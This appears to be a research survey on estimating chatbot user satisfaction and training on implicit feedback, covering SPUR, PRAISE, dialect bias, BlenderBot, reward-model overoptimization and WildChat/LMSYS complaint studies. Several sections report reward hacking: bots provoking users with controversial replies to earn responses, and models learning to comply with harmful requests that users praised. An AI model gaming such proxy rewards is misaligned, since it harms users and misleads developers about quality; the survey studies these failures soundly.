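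A model prompted to judge satisfaction needs a description of what satisfaction looks like, and a description written for one product may not suit another. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents SPUR, a method that learns the description from a small set of labelled conversations.

In SPUR, GPT-4 first reads conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down and lists up to three reasons for each rating. It then condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To score a new conversation, it checks whether each sign is present and, if so, rates from 1 to 10 how much the sign is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total, so it runs from −100 to 100. A conversation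 with 7 points for gratitude, 4 for negative feedback and nothing else would score 3. Other researchers have since used this score to measure user experience, as in *Speaking the Right Language* (2025).

SPUR used about 400 labelled conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and reached an F-score of 0.75 on other Copilot conversations. GPT-4 without a rubric reached 0.68, and a publicly available reward model reached 0.53. A much cheaper linear classifier trained on the same labels reached 0.73, so the main advantage of SPUR's rubric over that classifier on Copilot was that people could read the rubric.

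The Copilot rubric transferred poorly to other systems. Lin and colleagues applied it to MultiWOZ, SGD and ReDial (conversations about film recommendations), then learned a new rubric for each. The new rubrics raised the F-score by 21% on MultiWOZ and by 9–10% on the other two. Inaccurate information often left Copilot users dissatisfied, while MultiWOZ users were more often dissatisfied because the system took too little initiative or left them with an option they didn't really want.

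These gains required only 60–80 labelled conversations per dataset, which is encouraging for a team with a new product. But the sample has to include enough unhappy users, and Lin and colleagues made sure that each label had at least ten conversations. If 5% of users are dissatisfied, a team would need to check about 200 randomly chosen conversations to find ten with dissatisfied users.

Thumbs ratings are also questionable labels for users who never give them. In one week of Copilot traffic, users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in what they typed. A rubric learned from rated conversations could therefore miss some of the ways other users complain.

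### From whole conversations to single messages

SPUR scores a whole conversation, but a developer who wants to reward or penalise a particular response needs a score for each turn. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRAISE, which provides one. GPT-4 proposes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and a cheaper model writes five messages that would meet each one. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, then measures how closely each real message resembles the invented ones. A simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each criterion. PRAISE keeps the criteria that improve its predictions, shows GPT-4 which ones worked, and repeats the process. After training, it no longer needs a large language model, so scoring takes little compute.

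Kim and colleagues compared the methods on labelling messages as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied:

| Method | MultiWOZ, labels correct | SGD, labels correct | ReDial, labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with three examples | 45.8% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| SPUR | 49.8% | 48.4% | 56.1% |
| ASAP | 56.6% | 64.4% | 62.9% |
| PRAISE | 60.3% | 65.6% | 66.0% |

These scores are low, given that a program could label 40–50% of the messages in each dataset correctly by always answering "satisfied." SPUR did hardly better than this on SGD.

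Kim and colleagues say SPUR did poorly because it was designed for whole conversations. A sign such as repeated rephrasing takes several turns to appear, and a short message like "Yes, that works" may match none of SPUR's twenty signs. SPUR also had no neutral label, so Kim and colleagues treated scores near zero as neutral, using the cutoff that worked best on separate data. A message that matches few signs will therefore tend to be labeled neutral, whatever the user felt.

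The comparison also favours PRAISE because PRAISE and ASAP learned from 80% of each dataset, while GPT-4 saw three examples. ASAP came within one to four points of PRAISE despite working differently, which suggests that most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from training on labels from the same domain. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. Since Kim and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, their results don't show how PRAISE would do on unfamiliar conversations.

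A close fit to one dataset can be a sign that a model will do poorly on others. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), researchers trained models to predict what users write in various chat datasets. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with paid crowdworkers, predicted its own dataset better than any other model predicted theirs, but it did worst on every other dataset. Its low error on HH-RLHF may reflect the crowdworkers' formulaic prompts.

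The labeling rule can also change. Kim and colleagues counted average ratings below 3 as dissatisfied, which made 27% of MultiWOZ messages dissatisfied, compared with 6% under the labels in CAUSE, although both teams drew on the same annotation project. Before concluding that a new product has unhappier users than an old one, a developer should check that the labels for both products follow the same rule.

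### Errors that depend on dialect

Domain shift can also occur within a single product, because its users write differently. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled that half. SpanEmo, a popular fine-tuned classifier, wrongly labelled 60% of the non-angry tweets in African American English as angry, compared with 25% of the other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it still made them 2.8 times as often on African American English, and it missed joy four times as often. The labels came from only three speakers and the tweets from 2010–2014, so the exact ratios may not apply to chatbot messages today.

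If a developer treated detected anger as disapproval, errors like SpanEmo's would make it harder for a model to learn what speakers of African American English like. If the classifier caught all real anger, its false-anger rate would be b in the formula for expected reward, and 1 − a − b would be 0.40 for these speakers and 0.75 for other users. Training would then need about 3.5 times as many scores from these speakers to detect the same difference between two responses. A style of response that appeared mainly in their conversations would also earn less reward than it deserved.

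Newer open models have similar problems. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six of them on 17,479 tweets and on Gemini's translations of those tweets into Standard American English. Because translation might change the meaning, Gemini also translated each one back. Among tweets whose original and back-translation got the same sentiment label from the model being tested, Gemma 3 labeled the standard version differently 13% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 48% of the time. These percentages measure inconsistency rather than error, because nobody established which label was right.

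In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in reward models, which matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English and often preferred the mainstream version of a text.

Attempts to correct these differences have had modest results. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a GPT-based model that its developers had fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its false-anger rate was 2.6 times as high on African American English, barely better than GPT-4o-mini's 2.8. Activation steering was the most effective method for the six open models. It calculates a direction from the difference between the two dialects and adds it to a model's internal activations. With steering, Phi-4 labelled 86% of tweets the same in both dialects, up from 74%, and no model did better. Fine-tuning Phi-4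 to continue text in the right dialect raised its share only to 78%. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels from speakers of the dialect might work better.

Some rubrics may also underrate the satisfaction of reserved users. *BoRP* (2026) uses a five-point scale of user acceptance that gives a 5 for strong praise such as "Awesome", but a 4 for accepting the answer and moving on to the next task. A classifier fitted to all users at once cannot adjust for a user who never shows more enthusiasm than that. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that such models tend to suppress minority preferences.

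### Recalibrating scores

One remedy is to adjust scores to each user's habits. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested this using 90 Chinese-speaking users' own ratings of 6,474 chatbot replies. Existing methods' scores correlated weakly with those ratings, at below 0.04 for fine-tuned BERT classifiers, 0.13 for a version of SPUR and at most 0.21 for general LLM judges. The language models in this comparison were all Qwen3-8B, which is small, but *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) also found LLM judges unreliable at predicting real users' satisfaction, whether given zero, three or six examples.

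Wang and colleagues had the model summarise what each user had liked and disliked in other kinds of tasks, including what separated a 3 from a 4. They then recalibrated its scores by ranking the new replies to each user and assigning ratings in the same proportions as that user's past ratings. If a user had given a 5 to half of the earlier replies, the top half of the new ones would get a 5.

On a subset of 20 users, the summary raised agreement with the users' ratings from 0.07 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Recalibration raised it to 0.34, and replacing Qwen with GPT-5.4-mini raised it to 0.42. Even at 0.42, the scores are still rough guesses about any single reply.

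This recalibration also assumes that users are about as satisfied as they used to be. If someone who liked 80% of earlier replies now likes only 40%, the recalibrated classifier will still score about 80% of the new ones as satisfactory. The ranking of replies stays the same, so the scores could still help a developer choose between responses, but they can't show that satisfaction has fallen.

A monitor needs the overall rate to be right, even if individual labels are wrong. With known error rates, a developer can correct the share of users flagged as dissatisfied:

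true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

The classifier described earlier, which detects 60% of dissatisfied users and wrongly flags 10% of the others, flags 12.5% of users when 5% are dissatisfied. The formula corrects this to (12.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 5%.

The correction fails if the classifier's error rates are different on the new conversations. On the original MultiWOZ dialogues, Zephyr detected 37.5% of dissatisfied users and wrongly flagged 24.4% of the others. It flagged 48.7% of the combined original and rewritten dialogues. With these numbers, the formula gives a dissatisfied share of 186%, but the true share was 40%. To use the formula on a new product, a developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on labelled conversations from that product.

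### Adding unhappy examples

Another remedy is to train the classifier on more examples of dissatisfied users. Abolghasemi and colleagues found that the simplest way to do this, repeating the existing examples, helped little. With 20 copies of each dissatisfied dialogue in the training data, BERT's accuracy on the rewritten MultiWOZ dialogues rose from 3.5% to only 12%. On SGD, accuracy rose from 3% to 21% with ten copies but was only 4% with 20. Removing satisfied dialogues instead also worked poorly.

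Rewritten dialogues can add new kinds of dissatisfaction to the training data, which copies of existing dialogues can't. Abolghasemi and colleagues suggest training on such counterfactual examples, but they used theirs only for testing. In those tests, ASAP detected nearly half of the original dissatisfied dialogues but almost none of the rewritten ones. A classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites might instead learn to recognise deliberately spoiled replies and still miss ordinary bad ones. Training on rewritten dialogues and testing on natural ones would help show whether this happens, but the original MultiWOZ test set has only 40 dissatisfied dialogues, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck.

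## The sentiment of the user's next message as a training target: BlenderBot

Labelled conversations are scarce, but a deployed chatbot collects millions of user messages, and the sentiment of each can serve as a label for the chatbot's previous reply. Researchers tried this several years before the current generation of chatbots. The largest of these early tests used BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot.

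### Early experiments with users' reactions as rewards

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, logged conversations between people and more than 40 small chatbots, then used the people's reactions as rewards. They scored sentiment with DeepMoji, a model built to predict the emoji in tweets, by giving each of 64 emoji a positive or negative weight. Other rewards were based on the length of the conversation, how often the user typed "ha", and clicks on upvote and downvote buttons.

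They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed log and cannot try new replies on users during training. The algorithm estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and favours the word with the highest estimate. For words that rarely appear in the log, the estimates are little better than guesses, and the highest of many guesses is usually too high. Trying those words on users would expose the error, but offline training does not allow that, so the error remains. One bot trained this way asked a question every turn, made every message as long as possible and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

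Jaques and colleagues changed the training to use the lowest of several estimates for each word and to penalise drift from the original chatbot. The bots then wrote plausible sentences, but became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment with a larger log of 45,179 exchanges and a different starting chatbot. In both experiments, crowdworkers chatted with the bots and rated their quality from 1 to 7:

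| Reward | Quality, 2019 | Quality, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| Sentiment of the user's reply | 2.47 | 2.60 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | – |
| Sentiment of the bot's own messages | – | 1.90 |

Of the bots trained on a single reward, the one trained on users' sentiment had the highest quality rating both times. Its lead over the bot trained on votes was within the margin of error, which was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points for each rating. Jaques and colleagues think votes did worse because users rarely cast them, even when asked to. They dropped conversation length as a reward in 2020 because upvoted replies scored no higher on it.

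No reward raised quality above that of the original chatbot. In 2020, bots trained on a combination of rewards drew more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the original did, but users rated their quality lower (1.98–2.23, against 2.65) and gave them less favourable votes. The bots also repeated themselves more, perhaps because the log was small.

### How the BlenderBot study worked

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used nearly 70 times as much data. The dataset had 3.1 million bot messages and as many user messages from BlenderBot's public deployment between August 2022 and January 2023.

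The researchers first labelled each bot message good or bad according to the user's next message, using several rules. The simplest counted a bot message as good if the user replied at all. Other rules required the reply to have at least 5 words, or at least 20, to be positive or at least not negative in sentiment, or to express joy.

The sentiment scores came from a classifier trained on tweets, and the joy labels from a separate emotion classifier. Both struggled with very short messages, so the sentiment and joy rules also required at least five words. This minimum excludes many messages that the classifiers might misread, but it also means that the bot's message is labeled bad if the user replies "Thanks, that's great!" Replies from users who usually write short messages therefore rarely count as approval.

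Pang and colleagues then trained a second classifier, the reward model, to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the bot's message. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies to a conversation and kept the one with the highest score.

Users' reactions were hard to predict. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad messages, the classifiers were right 60–76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues abandoned rules based on how much longer the conversation would last, because accuracy stayed below 60%. Accuracy was even lower for predicting anger or disgust, at about 55%, so the classifiers learned more about what delights users than about what annoys them.

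### Conversation length and sentiment compared

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, with five people judging each pair. GPT-3.5 separately checked the replies for undesirable behaviour, and its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| What the user's next message had to be | Lead over BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
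|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Non-negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

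The evidence for these leads is weaker than Pang and colleagues' significance levels suggest. They report that the leads for 20-word and joyful messages were significant at the 5% level, and the lead for non-negative messages at the 10% level, but a two-sided sign test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.05 for 20-word messages and about 0.1 for joy. They also collected a second hundred comparisons only for the targets that had done well in the first hundred, which tends to exaggerate those targets' leads. The two best targets had smaller leads over a simpler method that picks the candidate to which BlenderBot assigns the highest probability: 7.5 points for 20-word messages and 4 for joy.

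The side effects differed more clearly. Rewarding any reply increased controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, while rewarding joy cut them to 8.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first target favoured messages that provoked users into answering. An angry reply counts as a success under that target, and a 20-word angry reply also counts under the length target. The rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% is less certain, since it amounts to about seven messages in 200.

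Most of the targets also made the bot ask for information more often. When the target was a non-negative message of at least five words, 60% of the chosen replies asked for information. Asking a question is an easy way to meet this target, because a neutral five-word answer counts even if the user didn't enjoy giving it.

Pang and colleagues caution that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations, such as ones about social injustice or a user's misfortunes. They did not test this, but the risk follows fairly directly from the joy rule. A user who has just described a bereavement is unlikely to answer joyfully even if the bot responds well. All 20 candidates reply to the same conversation, so the sad topic should lower all their scores, but a candidate that changes the subject to something cheerful could still score highest.

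One possible correction is to filter out bad replies. When Pang and colleagues discarded chosen replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the joy target's lead grew from 9.5 to about 17 points. However, they seem to have filtered only the new method's replies and not BlenderBot's. This would have raised the lead even if the two systems were equally good.

The study also used crowdworkers as judges, rather than the BlenderBot users whose approval it was trying to predict. The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which may have favoured the cheerful replies. Nobody sent the chosen replies to users to see whether the users answered more happily.

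### What choosing among 20 candidates can reveal

Pang and colleagues did not train BlenderBot on the classifier's scores. They cite earlier work in which choosing among samples performed about as well as reinforcement learning, and they warn that reinforcement learning on such imperfect classifiers might need protection against reward hacking.

Choosing among samples shows which of BlenderBot's existing replies a target favours, but not how far training would push the model towards them. With 20 candidates, no reply can become more than 20 times as likely, because it has only 20 chances to be sampled. A strange reply that BlenderBot would give once in 1,000 conversations could appear in at most one in 50, and a test of 200 conversations might miss it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so a rare reply can become common, as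 happened with the "python" trigger in the arithmetic experiments.

The same limit applies to the KL divergence from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates this divergence for the best of n samples as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.05 for 20 samples. Later work, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), treats the formula as an upper bound.

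Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and measured what happened to the large model's score as they optimised for a smaller one's. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For the best of n samples, the gain fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

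Pang and colleagues tested only n = 20, where d is about 1.43, and a single point cannot locate the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain there is 1.23 and the peak is at d = 5, far beyond any practical number of samples. If α = 1.2 and β = 0.24, the gain is the same, but the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 samples. Repeating the test with more samples would have helped distinguish these cases. It still would not have shown when reinforcement learning would reach its own peak, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement.

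More data can delay the peak, but only if the errors are random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Their comparisons were noisy but still favoured the better response on average, unlike the labels from users who reply at length to a provocation.

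Meta later found that full training went too far in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained mainly on annotators' preferences. For version 12, the reward model scored the new responses above the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In an A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep the new responses' win rate, as scored by the reward model, below 65%, and engagement improved again in the next three versions.

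### Later training on users' sentiment

Later researchers have trained models directly on the sentiment of the next message, but mostly with simulated users. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, give the clearest comparison. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, to help a simulated user with tasks such as making bookings. After each reply, the simulator produced the user's next message and emotion, which earned +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. A second reward depended on whether the user's task succeeded. Sentiment in this table is the average of the same −1 to +1 scores:

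| Reward | Llama, tasks completed | Llama, sentiment | Phi, tasks completed | Phi, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

Training Llama on sentiment alone made the simulated user happier but the model less useful. The share of details that its replies omitted or invented also rose, from 1.5% to 2.2%. After the same training, Phi's error rate also rose, but it completed slightly more tasks, so the harm to task success does not occur in every model. Adding the task reward reversed most of the damage to Llama, but also most of the gain in sentiment. The task reward requires a program that can check whether the user got what they wanted, which is feasible for a hotel booking but not for casual conversation.

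In *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a film recommender based on GPT-2, a model from 2019, using three rewards. One was the change in a user's sentiment after a recommendation. Before reinforcement learning, the right film appeared among the top five suggestions 42.3% of the time. This rose to 46.9% with the sentiment reward alone, 48.2% with the engagement reward alone, and 56% with all three rewards together.

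This is weak evidence about real users because the users and their engagement times were simulated. Satisfaction reportedly rose 17%, but it was measured as a weighted average of engagement and sentiment, both of which the model was trained to raise. The improvement in recommendations is more informative, though Yang and colleagues caution that results from simulated feedback may not hold in real situations.

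Several other projects use a simulated user's emotions as the training signal. *RLVER* (2025) uses an emotion score from 0 to 100, and *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) scores the user's emotion several turns later and trains on pairs of replies whose scores differ enough. A simulator can output its user's emotion directly, so these experiments don't have to infer it from a real person's words.

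*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) used transcripts of real conversations to train reward models to predict the valence of caregivers' replies to children. The reward models then scored the output of small language models during reinforcement learning. But parents' replies to toddlers are a poor proxy for customers' replies to a chatbot.

Developers with access to real users have tended to choose other signals. Nie and colleagues list five for Meta's social chat, and the sentiment of the next message is not among them. To help select training examples, they kept two of the five, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. The ten-minute signal resembles the "any reply" target that made BlenderBot more controversial, although it was only one of several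 influences on Meta's model.

Other recent methods rely less on tone. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a judge model to turn users' replies into rewards, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the content of complaints, such as a reminder to answer only yes or no. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes predicting what users do next, such as buying or returning an item, because users who have given up may still write politely. But actions are also biased signals, and a return may come weeks after the conversation that caused it.

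## Feedback extracted from chat logs: WildChat and LMSYS

A sentiment score reduces the user's next message to a number, which loses any explanation of what was wrong with the answer. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is neutral in tone but identifies what to fix. Researchers can study such messages in two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), which each contain about a million conversations. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

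Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call it noisy and report mixed results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that it is a strong signal and that the usual evaluations fail to show its value.

### Kinds of feedback

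Both studies use five categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great job!" |
| Rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That is incorrect" |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" |

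All the categories except praise count as negative. The last category is the least clear. Liu and colleagues apply it to requests for information the answer left out, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues apply it to doubts and requests to check the answer. A user who asks for more detail may have liked the answer so far.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They found feedback, most of it negative, in 43 of 74 second user messages on LMSYS (they dropped one conversation) and in 30 of 34 on WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories.

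*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate in a much larger count, using GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It reports that about 36% of follow-up messages gave feedback or refined the request, 55% made a new request and less than 2% were praise. A message such as "now add a chart" could be a new request or a sign that the first answer was incomplete, so the rate depends heavily on how researchers classify such messages. Neither count includes users who leave without replying.

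### How well a program finds feedback

Labeling a million conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do it. They tested it on the 109 conversations. When the task was only to detect whether a message contained feedback, 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback (precision), and it flagged 36% of all the messages that contained feedback (recall).

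GPT-4o-mini was right 41.6% of the time when it only had to decide whether a message contained feedback, but 55.4% of the time when it also had to separate praise from complaints. These figures can't come from the same answers about the same messages. A message correctly labelled as a complaint is also correctly labelled as feedback, so merging praise and complaints into one category can raise accuracy but never lower it.

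The two accuracies can't be meaningfully compared because the detailed results indicate that they were measured on different items. About 67% of the items in the yes-or-no test contained feedback, while the averages published for the three-way test imply that about 25% of its items did.

If 67% of the items contain feedback, flagging items at random would give a precision of 67%, but GPT-4o-mini's precision on the yes-or-no task was 61%. It flagged 36% of the messages with feedback and 47% of those without, so 1 − a − b is about −0.11. A capable language model is unlikely to do worse than chance at this task, so an error in matching its answers to the messages seems a better explanation.

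The three-way result is more believable but still poor. GPT-4o-mini found 58% of the complaints, but 70% of the messages it labelled as complaints were something else, and 1 − a − b is about 0.14. Liu and colleagues used automatic labels to choose their training data, so if the error rates were similar there, most of the "complaints" they trained on were not complaints.

### Why praise misleads

Using the labels to train a model towards responses that users praised and away from ones they criticised could teach it to comply with harmful requests. From each collection, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random, then scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the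 model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised a harmful answer to encourage the model to continue.

These users really were pleased, so rewarding even correctly detected praise would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues did not count how many praised responses were of this kind, and the difference in toxicity was small. Prompts that led to praise scored well below random prompts on a measure of prompt quality in LMSYS (0.18 against 0.31), but slightly above them in WildChat (0.33 against 0.31). LMSYS may contain more attempts to make models misbehave, since people visit Chatbot Arena to test them. In WildChat, perhaps some users were thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding request.

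Praise can also follow an ordinary failure. In *Learning through Discernment*, small Qwen models attempted shopping tasks for simulated users by day. Each night they trained on the attempts that a separate program labeled successful from the request and the user's reaction alone. When users gave up politely, one version of this program classified their thanks as approval, and three of five models collapsed after training on these failures on the first night. That version had seemed reliable on held-out reactions, where it gave a verdict on only 30% and misread just 2.9% of the negative ones as positive.

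A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five models stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks. Their results then declined, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged their own work. The lessons were still accurate, but there were few of them.

Feedback inferred from a user's words can't include information the user lacks. In a customer service test from the same study, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The program identified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

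### Training on answers rewritten after complaints

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints, and tested whether the content of a complaint helps more than the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to logged prompts, then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on those answers.

The study compared three sets of 20,000 new answers. The first set was for randomly chosen prompts. The second was for prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, but GPT-4o-mini saw neither the complaints nor the original answers. For the third, GPT-4o-mini saw both and revised the original answers to address the complaints. The study also tried KTO, a training method that makes responses marked as good more probable and responses marked as bad less probable.

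They tested the models on MTBench, which has 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which collects longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. The results for training on WildChat were:

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
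| Praised and criticised responses (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model, since training on that model's answers to random prompts also raised its scores greatly. When trained on WildChat answers that took the user's complaint into account, Vicuna and Mistral both scored about half a point higher on MTBench than when trained on new answers to the same prompts written without the complaint. On WildBench, however, Vicuna scored nearly 5 points lower and Mistral 20 points lower. With LMSYS data, the WildBench losses were smaller, at 4 points for Vicuna and 7.5 for Mistral, and only Vicuna improved on MTBench.

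Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tests reward different habits. WildBench requests are mostly clear and detailed, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. This is plausible given how they built the training data. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. GPT-4o-mini writes a vegan recipe, and the new model learns to give that recipe in reply to the original request, which did not mention vegan food. Thousands of such conversations teach the model to add requirements that nobody has stated.

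### Corrupted answers and real complaints

The pasta example comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who tested feedback in cases where they knew what was wrong with an answer. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four corrupted versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. Each version had one error, made by swapping cause and effect, replacing a name or number, reversing a logical condition or deleting a crucial detail. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.

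Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the corrupted answers, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions and chose the better one.

The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a collection of openly shared conversations with language models. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the issue and the other revision did not:

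| Answers | Reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the feedback version, all cases | Same, where only that version fixed the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 27% | 55% |
| Corrupted | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 51% | 81% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 35% | 54% |

Feedback raised the share of fixed issues in every row, and by more for Qwen, the smaller model. Vaguer complaints helped less. When the user only said the answer was wrong, the share fixed rose by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 32 when the user explained the fix. A thumbs-down carries no more information than saying the answer was wrong, so most of the benefit comes from the user's explanation.

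The last column is the main evidence that evaluations fail to show the value of feedback. A judge that recognised the fixes would choose the feedback version nearly every time, but with Gemini's revisions of real answers, the judge chose the other version in 63% of these cases.

The judge preferred o3's original answers to the corrupted ones 97–99% of the time, so it could detect the inserted errors when the answers differed in nothing else. The two revisions, however, also differed in wording and layout. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes and fewer substantive ones, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to polish.

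They also found that models have trouble judging the same problems they have trouble fixing. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare Qwen's revisions made with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix without help, but 72% on errors it could fix only with feedback. They speculate that user feedback contains information models lack, and that a model therefore can't rely solely on learning from itself or from a similar model.

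### How strong the evidence is on each side

The results on corrupted answers are fairly solid. Annotators confirmed that 92% of the 64 corrupted answers they checked were wrong, and their judgments of whether a revision fixed the error agreed well with the automatic check (0.81). But the last column covers a small and unusual group of 205 cases, since Gemini fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 corrupted answers without feedback, according to the automatic check. If the check wrongly failed the revision made without feedback in 3% of the cases where both revisions were right, that would account for about 50 of the 205. In those cases, the judge would have no reason to prefer the revision made with feedback, because both would be correct.

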